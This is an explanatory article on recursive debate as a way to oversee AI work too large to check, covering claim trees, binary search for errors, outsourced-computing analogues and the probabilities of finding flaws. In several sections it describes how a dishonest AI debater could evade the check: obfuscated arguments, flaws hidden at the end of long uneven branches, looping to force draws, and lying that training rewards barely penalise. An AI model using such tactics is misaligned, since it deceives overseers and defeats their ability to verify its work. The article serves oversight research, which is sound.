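# Recursive debate: finding a dishonest debater's error by splitting a disputed claim

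## What is recursive debate, and why split a claim?

Recursive debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems dispute a claim in front of a human. One defends the claim by splitting it into smaller claims, the other picks one of these to dispute, and the defender then splits that one. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the human to decide, and whichever system is right about it wins the whole debate. The method is a version of the scheme Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have studied it largely through complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems take, and through trials in which people stood in for the AI systems.

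### Work too long to check

AI developers train their systems partly on human ratings. A person scores what a system produces, and training shifts the system towards whatever scores well, so the result can only be as good as the scores. In *Writeup* (2020), an account of OpenAI's early debate experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues pointed out that an employer who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. They expected lay ratings to fail in the same way for an AI system that knows more physics than any human.

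A long piece of work is expensive to check even when each part is easy to understand. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But a developer who paid experts to read a whole contract that carefully would get only one training example for the money.

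Programmers who review each other's code already feel something like this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said they met a change that was too large at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. More said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted programming arrived (56%) than said it had become easier (22%). These are self-reports from one firm with a 9% response rate, and complaints about workload don't show that reviewers missed bugs. But one developer interviewed for the study described an AI-written fix that solved its own problem and broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail,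 which the team noticed only after the code had gone in.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how to give accurate feedback on work that people can no longer check directly. Having another AI system review the work doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to know whether the reviewer is right.

### Two systems trained against each other

Irving and colleagues started from that regress. A person who can't judge an answer may be able to judge it once somebody points out a flaw, but the alleged flaw may also be hard to judge and may have a flaw of its own, and so on. They proposed turning the regress into a game in which two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which side gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so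 one side's gain is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport offices at the start, and may have changed sides twice by now, but only needs to follow the line of argument the debaters chose, without hearing the merits of every possible destination.

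The developer trains a model through self-play, having it debate a copy of itself many times with the judge's verdict as the reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. The comparison explains much of debate's appeal, because a novice who can't assess a master's move can still count the score when the game is over. Human verdicts are expensive, so another model can learn to imitate the judge and decide most of the debates.

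The transcript of any single debate matters less than the training signal that debate should provide. After enough rounds, a model that has learned to win debates should also give correct answers. A user could then ask it a question and take its opening answer without a debate. A win in a single debate is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms, as Elizabeth Barnes, who ran many of OpenAI's trials with human debaters, told Filan on the podcast AXRP.

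Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. In OpenAI's first trials, where the debaters wrote free text, it often failed because the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues responded with recursive debate, in which the debaters had to settle on one claim, the next round dealt only with that claim, and the judge's opinion of the last and narrowest round decided the whole debate.

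### The code-review example

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a debate might run. An AI system has written a large, complex change to a program. The *arguer* (called the prover, debater A or Alice in the papers) is the system that claims the change works. The *challenger* (debater B or Bob) is the system that disputes this claim. Either debater may be honest or dishonest. The *judge*, a human or a stand-in for one, can decide only small claims.

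1. The challenger says that one particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
2. The arguer traces through the function on that input, step by step, and says that the value is right.
3. The challenger disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program borrows). The library function, it says, doesn't behave as the arguer has claimed.
4. The arguer cites the library's documentation.
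5. The challenger replies that the version of the library in the production environment, where the program will actually run, differs from the one in the documentation.

The judge then settles the dispute by looking up the version number. Anyone with access to the system can check it in a minute or so, while reading the change that started the dispute might take an expert days.

This thought experiment generously assumes that the challenger disputes the faulty part at every turn. If it had disputed a function that worked, the arguer could have defended that function truthfully, and the judge would have found nothing wrong with a faulty program.

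### The claim tree

To see what the challenger has to get right, it helps to take a case small enough to write out in full. Suppose that the arguer has added up nine invoices. That takes eight additions, each of which adds one more invoice to the running total. The arguer claims that all eight are correct, and defends the claim by splitting it in half, then splitting the halves:

- Original claim: additions 1 to 8 are correct.
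- After one split: additions 1 to 4 are correct; additions 5 to 8 are correct.
- After two splits: 1 and 2 are correct; 3 and 4 are correct; 5 and 6 are correct; 7 and 8 are correct.
- After three splits: eight claims, each about one addition.

The whole arrangement is a *claim tree*, drawn with its root, the original claim, at the top. The eight claims in the bottom row are its *leaves*, which are small enough for the judge to decide directly. N is the number of leaves, so N = 8 here. The *depth*, d, is the number of splits between the original claim and a leaf, here three. The *width*, q, is the number of parts into which each claim splits, here two. An evenly split tree has N = q^d leaves, so halving gives N = 2^d.

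A debate follows one path through the tree, from the original claim to a single leaf. In the basic protocol, the challenger chooses the path, and only the leaf at the end goes to the judge. Irving and colleagues observed that long arguments are usually long because they branch, and that one can rearrange even a long sequential argument into a shallow tree by stating the conclusion of the first half and then choosing which half to discuss in detail.

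Splitting means the arguer has to state only the parts of whichever claim is currently in dispute, rather than write out every leaf so that the challenger can point at a bad one. This matters because an AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that no human can judge, and the version in human-sized steps may be far longer than the system's own computation. Brown-Cohen, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), warns that this version can be too long for the AI system to produce at all. If its length grew as the square of the system's own computation, a million steps would become a trillion.

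### Why a false claim must have a false part

The invoice total is the conclusion of a *conjunctive argument*, which establishes its conclusion only if every part is true. In logical notation, the claim C is A₁ AND A₂ AND … AND A_q. Its denial is (not A₁) OR (not A₂) OR … OR (not A_q). So if a conjunctive claim is false, at least one of its parts is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats this way of combining claims as the classic debate strategy. The claim that most published studies support a drug is not conjunctive, because it can still be true if a few of the studies are bad.

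The same fact applies at each level. Suppose that addition 6 is wrong and the other seven are right, each taken as a step from the running total before it. Then "additions 5 and 6 are correct" is false, and so are "additions 5 to 8 are correct" and the original claim. Of the tree's 15 claims, these three and the leaf about addition 6 are false, and the other 11 are true. That leaf is a *flawed leaf*, meaning one where the arguer's statement is false. Every false conjunctive claim has at least one flawed leaf below it, and an unbroken line of false claims connects the two. If the challenger follows that line, the judge will see the error.

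For this to work, the parts together must establish the claim. A dishonest debater could offer true statements that don't establish the conclusion, and then no part would be false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) treats an argument as flawed if any claim doesn't follow from the claims beneath it, even when those are all true. Its rules let a debater dispute the inference as well as the parts. If "these parts together establish the claim" is counted as one more part, a false claim must again have at least one false part. In the invoice example, there is little to dispute about the inference, because additions 1 to 4 and additions 5 to 8 obviously make up all eight.

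### Knowing that there is an error, and knowing where

So if a claim is false, a path to an error exists. Whether the challenger can find it depends on what the challenger can compute.

When Irving and colleagues proved their theorem about which problems debate can settle, they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Such an *unbounded* debater can check every leaf of any tree, however large, and locate any error before it says anything. A *bounded* debater, like any real machine, can carry out only a limited number of steps, and forty rounds of halving produce about 1.1 trillion leaves. Nobody thought real AI systems would be unbounded, but Barnes and Christiano describe a hope that a trained model would have internal representations that let it handle problems whose human-readable versions are exponentially large, and that it could unpack just the relevant parts for the judge.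 By the end of 2020, they had come to regard this hope as overly optimistic.

A bounded debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. ("Know", for a debater, means roughly that it can compute the right answer when asked.) If the challenger in the invoice example has seen the bank statement, on which the same nine payments come to a different total, it knows that one of the eight additions is wrong, but not which one. It could redo all eight additions, but it could not redo a trillion. This situation is not unusual. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's reason for believing an answer often has a quite different structure from any argument that a layperson could follow step by step. An expert challenger may therefore have good grounds for being sure that the arguer's conclusion is false, but be unable to tell from them which step is wrong.

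The challenger must still choose between "additions 1 to 4" and "additions 5 to 8". If it picks the half without the error, every claim that the arguer must defend from then on is true. The judge will inspect one correct addition, and the false total will stand, because under the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using in 2020, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest arguer may even build an "obfuscated argument", in which neither debater can locate the error. Splitting a claim therefore exposes the error reliably only if the challenger knows which half contains it, and the logic of AND doesn't guarantee that.

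## How does halving find an error when the honest debater can tell which half is false?

A challenger that can redo the additions in the invoice example will always pick the half with the error. It can use binary search, which halves the disputed stretch each round. This method works for any computation that proceeds in definite steps.

### The procedure

Take a computation of T steps. After each step the machine is in some *state*, meaning the full contents of its memory. Both debaters agree on the first state, because it is the input. The arguer announces the last state and claims that all T steps leading to it are correct. (T is a power of two here. If it isn't, the arguer can pad the record with steps that do nothing.)

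1. The arguer splits the disputed steps into two halves and states what was in the machine's memory at the midpoint.
2. There are now two smaller claims: that the first half of the steps leads from the starting state to the stated midpoint, and that the second half leads from the stated midpoint to the end.
3. The challenger names the half that it says is false.
4. The debaters do the same with that half, and go on until one step is left.
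5. The judge carries out that step. If the result differs from the arguer's, the challenger wins the debate, and otherwise the arguer wins.

Irving and colleagues described this protocol for simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. To find the false half, the challenger runs the computation itself and compares its midpoint state with the arguer's. If the states differ, the first half is false. If they match, the first half is true, so the second must be false.

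The claim tree for this procedure has width 2 and depth log₂ T, and its leaves are single steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the natural decomposition, and it exists for anything a machine can check in T steps. They also let the machine query a *human-judgement oracle*, a mathematical stand-in for the judge that answers one small question per query and whose inner workings can't be inspected. The "computation" can therefore be a written plan that a person could follow, such as a checklist for reviewing a contract in which one step is to decide whether a clause is ambiguous.

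### Why a false claim stays in play

Suppose the arguer's original claim is false and covers T steps. We can show by induction that after k rounds the disputed claim is false and covers T/2^k steps. This is true before the first round, when k = 0. If it is true after k rounds, then at least one half of the disputed claim is false, because the claim is the AND of its two halves. The challenger can tell which half is false and names it, so after k + 1 rounds the disputed claim is false and covers T/2^(k+1) steps. After log₂ T rounds it covers a single step, and the judge finds that step wrong.

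An honest challenger's ability to defeat a false claim is called *soundness*. A protocol also needs *completeness*, which means that an honest arguer with a true claim can win. Halving has this property because if the arguer states the true midpoint each time, both halves are true in every round, and the challenger can only lead the judge to a correct step.

The induction works even if the error moves during the debate. The arguer has not written out its record in advance, so a dishonest arguer can make up each midpoint as the debate goes on and move the error to whichever half it thinks the challenger will ignore. But the challenger chooses a half only after seeing the midpoint, and one of the two halves is false whatever midpoint the arguer states.

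The argument also doesn't require exactly two parts or joining them with AND. Li and colleagues prove the same step for any agreed rule that computes the answer to a question from the answers to its parts. In their protocol, the arguer loses at once if its answers to the parts don't yield its answer to the whole under that rule. If its answers to the parts were all correct, its answer to the whole would be correct too, so when the answer to the whole is wrong, at least one of the others must be wrong.

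### An error at step 700

Suppose T = 1,024 and the arguer's record goes wrong at step 700. The arguer carries out steps 701 to 1,024 correctly, but from a wrong intermediate result, so every state from step 700 onwards differs from the true one. The challenger has done the computation correctly.

| Round | Midpoint: state after step | Does the arguer's state match the challenger's? | Half the challenger disputes | Steps left |
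|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | no | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | yes | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 700 | 1 |

In round 2, the arguer's state after step 768 and its final answer are both wrong, but the claim about steps 769 to 1,024 is true, because those steps do lead from that wrong state to that wrong answer. A challenger that disputed the second half because it ends in a wrong answer would lose.

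The judge carries out one step, whereas someone checking the whole record would carry out 1,024. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so a record of about a million steps takes 20 rounds, and the judge still checks only one step. The challenger still had to carry out all 1,024 steps to fill in the third column of the table.

The judge must still be able to decide that last step, and Irving and colleagues were not sure that people always could. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement about a "free functor" follows from three others that they both accept. Someone who knows basic mathematics could see that it does without knowing what a functor is. But Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether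 people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand.

### The same search in outsourced computing

Computer scientists had already used this search to settle disputes between ordinary computers. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak machine that pays several servers to do the same large job. Their protocol gives the client the correct result if at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the job's length. They called this refereed delegation of computation, because the client referees disagreements between the servers, and they built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), reports that it was practical on commercial cloud servers.

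*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), a system for outsourcing computations over large public logs such as the Bitcoin blockchain, uses this search when two servers return different results. For a job of n steps, the client asks both servers for their state after n/2 steps. If they agree, it asks for the state after 3n/4 steps, and otherwise for the state after n/4. It keeps halving the disputed range until it finds a step m after which the servers agree and a step m + 1 after which they don't. Such a point must exist because the servers start from the same input and end with different outputs. The honest server can then show that it carried out step m + 1 correctly.

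If one server had made the error at step 700, the client would ask about the same ten midpoints as in the table, in the same order. The client can tell which half is false from where the two servers' answers match, so nobody has to name it. This works only because the honest server has run the whole job and can give the correct state at every midpoint.

A state may run to gigabytes, so the servers send the client a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so a server that has sent one can't later pretend that its memory held something else. If the hash is built up from hashes of small pieces of memory, in a structure called a Merkle tree, a server has to reveal only the few pieces that the disputed step used. The referee's work on a job of T steps and S cells of memory then grows only as log T + log S, according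 to Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. A customer who pays for a long training run can't easily tell whether the provider stopped early or planted a backdoor in the model. In the protocol, two providers train the same model. If their results differ, the referee finds the training step at which they diverged, then the single operation within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

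They also split the training run into more than two parts at a time, which makes the claim tree wider and shallower than halving does. Each provider saves, say, 20 checkpoints during training, and the referee compares all 20 fingerprints at once. The providers then rerun only the disputed twentieth, saving 20 new checkpoints within it, and repeat the process. The extra training comes to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … of the original run, or a little over 5%. With 100 checkpoints it falls to about 1%, but a model with eight billion parameters then needs terabytes of storage.

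The honest provider still has to do the entire training run. Arun and colleagues say the method takes at least twice as much computation in total as the job alone, and less than ten times as much in their implementation. Cryptographic proofs of correctness take far more, which they put at no less than 10,000 times the computation needed to run the program. But if every provider is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result.

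### When no single step is false

Two honest providers may also disagree. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ and then 1 gives 1, while adding −10²⁰ and 1 first and then 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 1 disappears in the rounding. Different graphics chips add in different orders, so a referee could find a first disagreement between two honest runs. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that keeps the order of additions the same, which increased the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%.

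Irving and colleagues had found a harder form of the problem in simulations that involve chance. Suppose the arguer claims to have simulated 1,000 coin tosses and got heads every time. Each toss is possible on its own, so the challenger can't point to a false step, but nobody should accept the whole record as a typical sample. In theory, the problem can be solved by making the source of randomness part of the question, so that only one sequence of tosses is correct. Irving and colleagues thought real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open. The halving proof therefore covers deterministic computations, in which each state determines the next.

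### How far debate reaches when computing power is unlimited

For deterministic computations, Irving and colleagues asked how hard a question debate could settle if the debaters had unlimited computing power. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

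They compared debate with *PSPACE*, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These computations can be extremely long because a machine can reuse its memory. For example, a machine could count the primes among all numbers of up to 200 bits by testing each number in turn and remembering only its place and the count so far. It would need very little memory but would have to test 2²⁰⁰ numbers. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns also belongs to PSPACE.

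Their theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom debate gives the right answer if both sides play optimally and the number of statements is polynomial. Without debaters, such a judge can settle only problems it can solve itself. With one system that offers evidence, it can settle the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof the judge can check quickly.

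The additional power comes from alternating moves. If the arguer makes one statement x and the challenger replies with y, the arguer wins under optimal play exactly when there is an x such that for every y the judge decides in its favour. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H the judge. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues' proof is only two sentences long because a textbook theorem already puts every PSPACE problem into this form.

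Halving gives a good idea of why that theorem holds. Write R(A, B, k) for the claim that a machine gets from state A to state B in 2^k steps. That is true exactly when

∃M: R(A, M, k − 1) AND R(M, B, k − 1).

An AND of two claims is the same as "for every half, the claim about that half is true", so the arguer supplies the midpoint M and the challenger chooses a half. After k exchanges, a single step remains, which the judge can check. A machine with s bits of memory has at most 2^s possible states, and it can't repeat a state if it is to finish. So it runs for at most 2^s steps, and s halvings are enough. With s = 100, the computation could have more than 10³⁰ steps, and the debate would have 100 rounds.

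### Where the proof uses unlimited power

The theorem relies on the challenger making the winning reply whenever one exists, which follows from the assumption that the debaters are computationally unbounded and play optimally. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies.

Their prime-counting example shows what the challenger has to do. Suppose the arguer claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The challenger finds only two in the second range, 11 and 13, and disputes that count. The arguer then claims there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The challenger disputes the second count again, and the arguer splits it into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. After the next dispute, the arguer claims that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5.

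In every round, the judge only checks that the two smaller counts add up to the larger one, but the challenger must know how many primes each range really contains. That's easy for numbers below 16, but for numbers of 200 bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. A dishonest debater can make up two counts that add up to the right sum with almost no computation.

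Li and colleagues make the general point that finding the flawed part may be far harder than producing the parts, and they call this a serious obstacle for bounded debaters.

In all these cases, the successful challengers can feasibly work out whether each half is true. This takes 1,024 steps in the 1,024-step example, and in outsourced computing it takes one more run of a job that the honest server has already agreed to do. In the PSPACE theorem, the debaters have unlimited computation. The challenger doesn't always have to redo the work. For the nine invoices, a bank statement showing the balance after each payment would work just as well. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which extends refereed delegation to judging the quality of AI models, allows the competing parties' advantage over the learner to come from computing power, access to the correct answers, or knowledge of the models. A challenger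 with none of these would have to guess in each round, and would reach step 700 in one debate out of 1,024 on average.

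## How often do random choices of halves reach the error?

A challenger that chooses a half at random in each round reaches the error only if every choice is right. In the invoice example, where only addition 6 is wrong, it must choose additions 5 to 8, then 5 and 6, then 6. Each choice is right with probability 1/2, so the challenger reaches the error with probability 1/8, and the false total stands with probability 7/8.

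Exactly one sequence of d choices leads to each leaf of an evenly split tree, so random choices reach any given leaf with probability 1/2^d, or 1/N. If k of the N leaves are flawed, random choices reach a flawed one with probability k/N. If the arguer wins whenever the debate ends at a *sound* leaf, one whose statement is true, then a dishonest arguer wins with probability 1 − k/N.

A dishonest arguer might make up its argument during the debate instead of fixing the tree in advance. As long as it can't predict the coin, this doesn't let it push the chance of reaching the error below 1/N. At least one half of any false claim is false, so each toss leaves a false claim in dispute with probability at least 1/2. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee that holds for any strategy the arguer uses. A challenger that always took the first half would have no such guarantee, because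 an arguer that noticed could put the error in the second half every time.

A challenger that knows nothing about the error's location cannot do better than 1/N by choosing halves in some other way. If the arguer puts a single flaw in a leaf picked at random, every path through the tree has the same 1/N chance of ending at that leaf.

If judges counted a sound leaf against the arguer, honest arguers would lose every debate, because an honest argument always ends at a sound leaf. A sound leaf is very weak evidence that the argument is right. If a tree has 20 splits, and the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument has no flaw and that it has exactly one, then after seeing one sound leaf the judge should put the chance that the argument is right at 50.00002%.

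### Reaching a leaf is not reaching the flaw

A challenger that chooses halves at random reaches a leaf after log₂ N choices, just as one that searches does, but it rarely reaches the flawed leaf. In the search for step 700, each comparison of midpoint states ruled out half of the remaining steps, while a coin toss gives no information about which half contains the error. Similarly, ten questions are enough to find a number between 1 and 1,024 if somebody answers "higher" or "lower" each time, but ten guesses with no answers almost never are.

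A wrong choice also can't be reversed. If there is one flaw, half of all random debates go wrong in the first round and three quarters by the end of the second. On average, the first wrong choice comes in round two. In a 20-round debate, the arguer can then spend the remaining 18 rounds truthfully defending true claims.

### Running the debate again

A tree with 20 splits has 1,048,576 leaves, so one debate finds a single flaw with a probability of about one in a million.

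The odds are much better if 1% of the leaves are flawed, which here means about 10,500 of them. Each debate then finds a flaw with probability 1%, and 300 independent debates find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, compared with about 1 in 3,500 if there is only one flaw. With 1% of the leaves flawed, the odds would be the same at 30 splits. But these odds apply only if the arguer keeps the same tree in every debate. If it can write a new argument each time, it may need fewer flaws.

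Finding a single flaw takes N debates on average. After N debates, the chance of having found it is only about 63%, because random choices often return to leaves the judge has already seen. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3.1 million debates. Someone who read the leaves in order would be certain to find the flaw within 1,048,576 checks, without needing 20 rounds of argument before each one.

Barnes and Christiano therefore saw no point in repeating debates on this scale. They wrote that if there were enough computation to check that many steps, both debaters could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same choice for the basic protocol, which must either let some false claims through or expand the entire tree.

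A cleverer way of choosing which leaves to check wouldn't help much. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for conjunctive arguments that is close to the number of questions needed to check every leaf. Suppose that every leaf is sound and that a checker may ask the judge about m of the N leaves. Some leaf then has at most an m/N chance of being checked. If only that leaf were false, the original claim would be false, but the checker would notice only if it asked about that leaf. A checker that gives the right answer at least 95% of the time in both situations therefore needs at least 0.9 × N questions, or about 944,000 for a tree with 20 levels of splits.

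The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, choose each question based on earlier answers, and get help from an honest challenger. But it assumes that the only way to learn anything about the leaves is to ask the judge. A challenger with another source of knowledge, like the bank statement in the invoice example, may do far better.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if random choices would find a flaw if the argument failed. The argument must be either small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many. For robust arguments, a suitably weighted random choice can take much less work than reading every leaf. They thought debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to understand, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

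### A challenger that is usually right

Most challengers would know something about which half is false. Suppose there is one flaw, and in each round the challenger picks the false half with probability p, independently of the other rounds. The challenger then reaches the flaw after d rounds with probability p^d.

| Right in each round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
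| p = 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| p = 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 74% |

Over 20 rounds, a challenger that picks the correct half 90% of the time finds the flaw about 127,000 times as often as one that chooses at random, but it still loses seven debates out of eight. Repeating the debate is practical because finding the flaw takes about eight debates on average, but only if the challenger makes different mistakes each time. If it misjudges the same split in every debate, more debates won't help, and a dishonest arguer would learn in training to find such splits.

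If the challenger has an error rate of e in each round, it succeeds over d rounds with probability (1 − e)^d, which is close to exp(−ed) when e is small. To keep the same chance of success in a longer debate, its error rate has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/d. For an even chance, e can be at most about 0.69/d. The exact limits, rounded, are 6.7% for 10 rounds, 3.4% for 20 and 2.3% for 30. For a 90% chance over 20 rounds, the challenger can average only about one mistake in 190 choices.

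This is demanding, but it gets harder only slowly as arguments grow. Going from a million leaves to a trillion doubles the number of rounds and so halves the permitted error rate. The serious problem is that an arguer can reduce the challenger's accuracy to 50% by splitting its own claim into parts that neither debater can judge.

The challenger's accuracy may also change during the debate. Early claims cover so much that it may have to guess, while near the bottom it can check everything left. Suppose it can check 1,024 leaves of a tree with 1,048,576. It guesses for ten rounds, until 1,024 leaves remain, and then checks them all. It finds the flaw only if all ten guesses were right, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Reading 1,024 leaves at random would give it the same chance, because they make up 1/1,024 of the tree.

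### Uneven trees and wider splits

All of this assumes that the arguer splits its claims evenly. In an uneven tree, if a leaf has ℓ splits above it, random halving reaches it with probability 1/2^ℓ, however many leaves the tree has.

A dishonest arguer can exploit this by putting its flaw at the end of a long branch. Suppose it splits the claim about the eight additions into "addition 1 is correct" and "additions 2 to 8 are correct", then splits off addition 2, and so on. Half of the debates will end at addition 1. Addition 8 lies below seven splits, so the challenger reaches it in one debate in 128, compared with one in eight if every split were even. In a chain with 21 leaves, the challenger reaches the last one in about one debate in a million, though a person could read all 21 in a few minutes.

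One remedy is to choose each part with a probability proportional to the number of leaves below it. In the chain of eight, the challenger would pick addition 1 with probability 1/8 and the rest with probability 7/8, and every leaf would again have a 1/8 chance of being reached. This requires knowing how many leaves each part contains, which is easy when the claim is about a computation with a known number of steps, because the rules can require equal halves. It is harder for an argument in ordinary language, where perhaps neither side knows how much explanation a claim will need. The rules could require the arguer to state a size for each part and stay within it, but an honest arguer that underestimated the size would then be unable to finish its explanation.

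Splitting each claim into more parts doesn't improve a random challenger's chances. With q parts at each split, d random choices reach a given leaf with probability 1/q^d, which is still 1/N for a tree with N leaves. Twenty halvings and four splits into 32 parts both give 1,048,576 leaves and odds of about one in a million.

Fewer rounds would help a challenger with partial knowledge if each choice stayed equally reliable. At 90% accuracy per choice, the challenger succeeds 66% of the time over four rounds but only 12% over 20. However, picking the false part out of 32 is harder than picking the false half. If the challenger does it by halving the 32 parts five times in its head, and each halving is right 90% of the time, its accuracy per round is 59% and its chance of success over four rounds is again 12%.

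### Who makes the choice?

So far the challenger has always chosen which half to pursue. In OpenAI's earlier rules, Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled how to choose among the objections still in dispute, so to be conservative they let the malicious debater choose. That would be a very harsh test in a claim tree, because an arguer that knows where its only flaw lies can pick the sound half in the first round, and the judge will never see the flaw.

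Barnes told Filan (2021) that a judge who chose which half to pursue would be guessing every time, because only the debaters know which line of attack will eventually expose a lie.

Barnes and Christiano also mention letting both debaters propose where to go next and picking one proposal at random. This takes away most of what the challenger gains from its knowledge. Suppose both debaters know where the only flaw is. Whenever the arguer's proposal is picked, the debate moves to a sound half and can no longer reach the flaw. The challenger's proposal must therefore be picked in every round, which happens with probability 1/2^d, so a challenger that could have found the flaw every time now finds it in an average of one debate in N. If the arguer knows where the flaw is but the challenger is guessing, the challenger must also guess right in every round, and its chance falls to 1/4^d, or 1/N².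 With 20 rounds, that is about one in a trillion.

| Who chooses in each round | Both debaters know where the flaw is | Only the arguer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger | 1 | 1/N | 1/N |
| The judge, by guessing | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |
| A debater picked by coin toss | 1/N | 1/N² | 1/N |
| The arguer | 0 | 0 | 1/N |

The last column has the same value in every row. When neither debater knows where the flaw is, it makes no difference which of them chooses.

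Picking the chooser at random also allowed *looping*, in which a dishonest debater asked the same question again whenever it had control. The debate might then go on indefinitely without reaching a claim the judge could understand. Barnes told Filan that her team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing draws as about it winning, because a method is unusable if its debates keep ending in draws.

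Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose a branch, a rule they called *recursion payments*. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, it gives up the points and chooses. If both are, a random draw decides between them. An honest debater that knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and earn them all back when it reaches the mistake. A dishonest debater that disputes a sound argument, or keeps returning to the same question, never reaches anything that would earn its points back.

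Some made-up prices show which debaters this rule favours. Suppose exposing a flaw earns one point, each choice costs 0.01 points, and the debate has 20 rounds in which only the challenger pays. A challenger that knows where the flaw is pays 0.20 and finishes 0.80 ahead. One that disputes a true claim finishes 0.20 behind, as does an honest challenger that has to guess, except in about one debate in a million. If the honest challenger were 90% accurate in each round, it would earn only 0.12 on average, less than the 0.20 it paid, and would do better not to pay at all. At 99% accuracy, it would finish 0.62 ahead on average.

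Recursion payments thus reward a debater that can find a flaw. They don't help an honest challenger that knows there's an error but can't find it. For guessing to gain points on average, the payments for all 20 choices would have to total less than a millionth of a point, and a dishonest debater could then loop while losing almost no points.

### What the model learns from random choices

A developer runs debates to train a model, so a dishonest arguer's failures have to lower its rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues look at the *reward gap*, the difference between an arguer's average reward for telling the truth and its average reward for lying. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an honest arguer averages 1 and an arguer with a single flawed leaf averages 1 − 1/q^d. The gap is 1/q^d, and the challenger needs about q^d debates on average to catch a flaw once.

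In game theory, any positive gap is enough to make honesty the better strategy. But a model in training learns from the rewards it actually receives. Suppose a training run includes 100,000 debates in which the arguer defends a false claim with one flaw among a million leaves. The challenger has a 91% chance of never finding the flaw in any of them. In that case, the arguer receives exactly the same rewards as if it had been honest throughout.

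A developer could run more debates, especially with a model as the judge. A million may be feasible, but each further split doubles the number needed, reaching about a trillion at 40 splits. Rewarding the challenger in every round for choosing the half that contains the error would give it feedback long before the last leaf. However, someone would have to know which half to reward, and the challenger could use that knowledge instead of guessing.

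Judges also make mistakes, which can hide a gap this small. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one sound leaf in 1,000. With 20 splits and one flaw, these false alarms are about 1,000 times as common as real catches, and they affect honest and dishonest arguers almost equally. A developer would have to compare about two billion honest debates with two billion dishonest ones for the gap to be even as large as the statistical noise.

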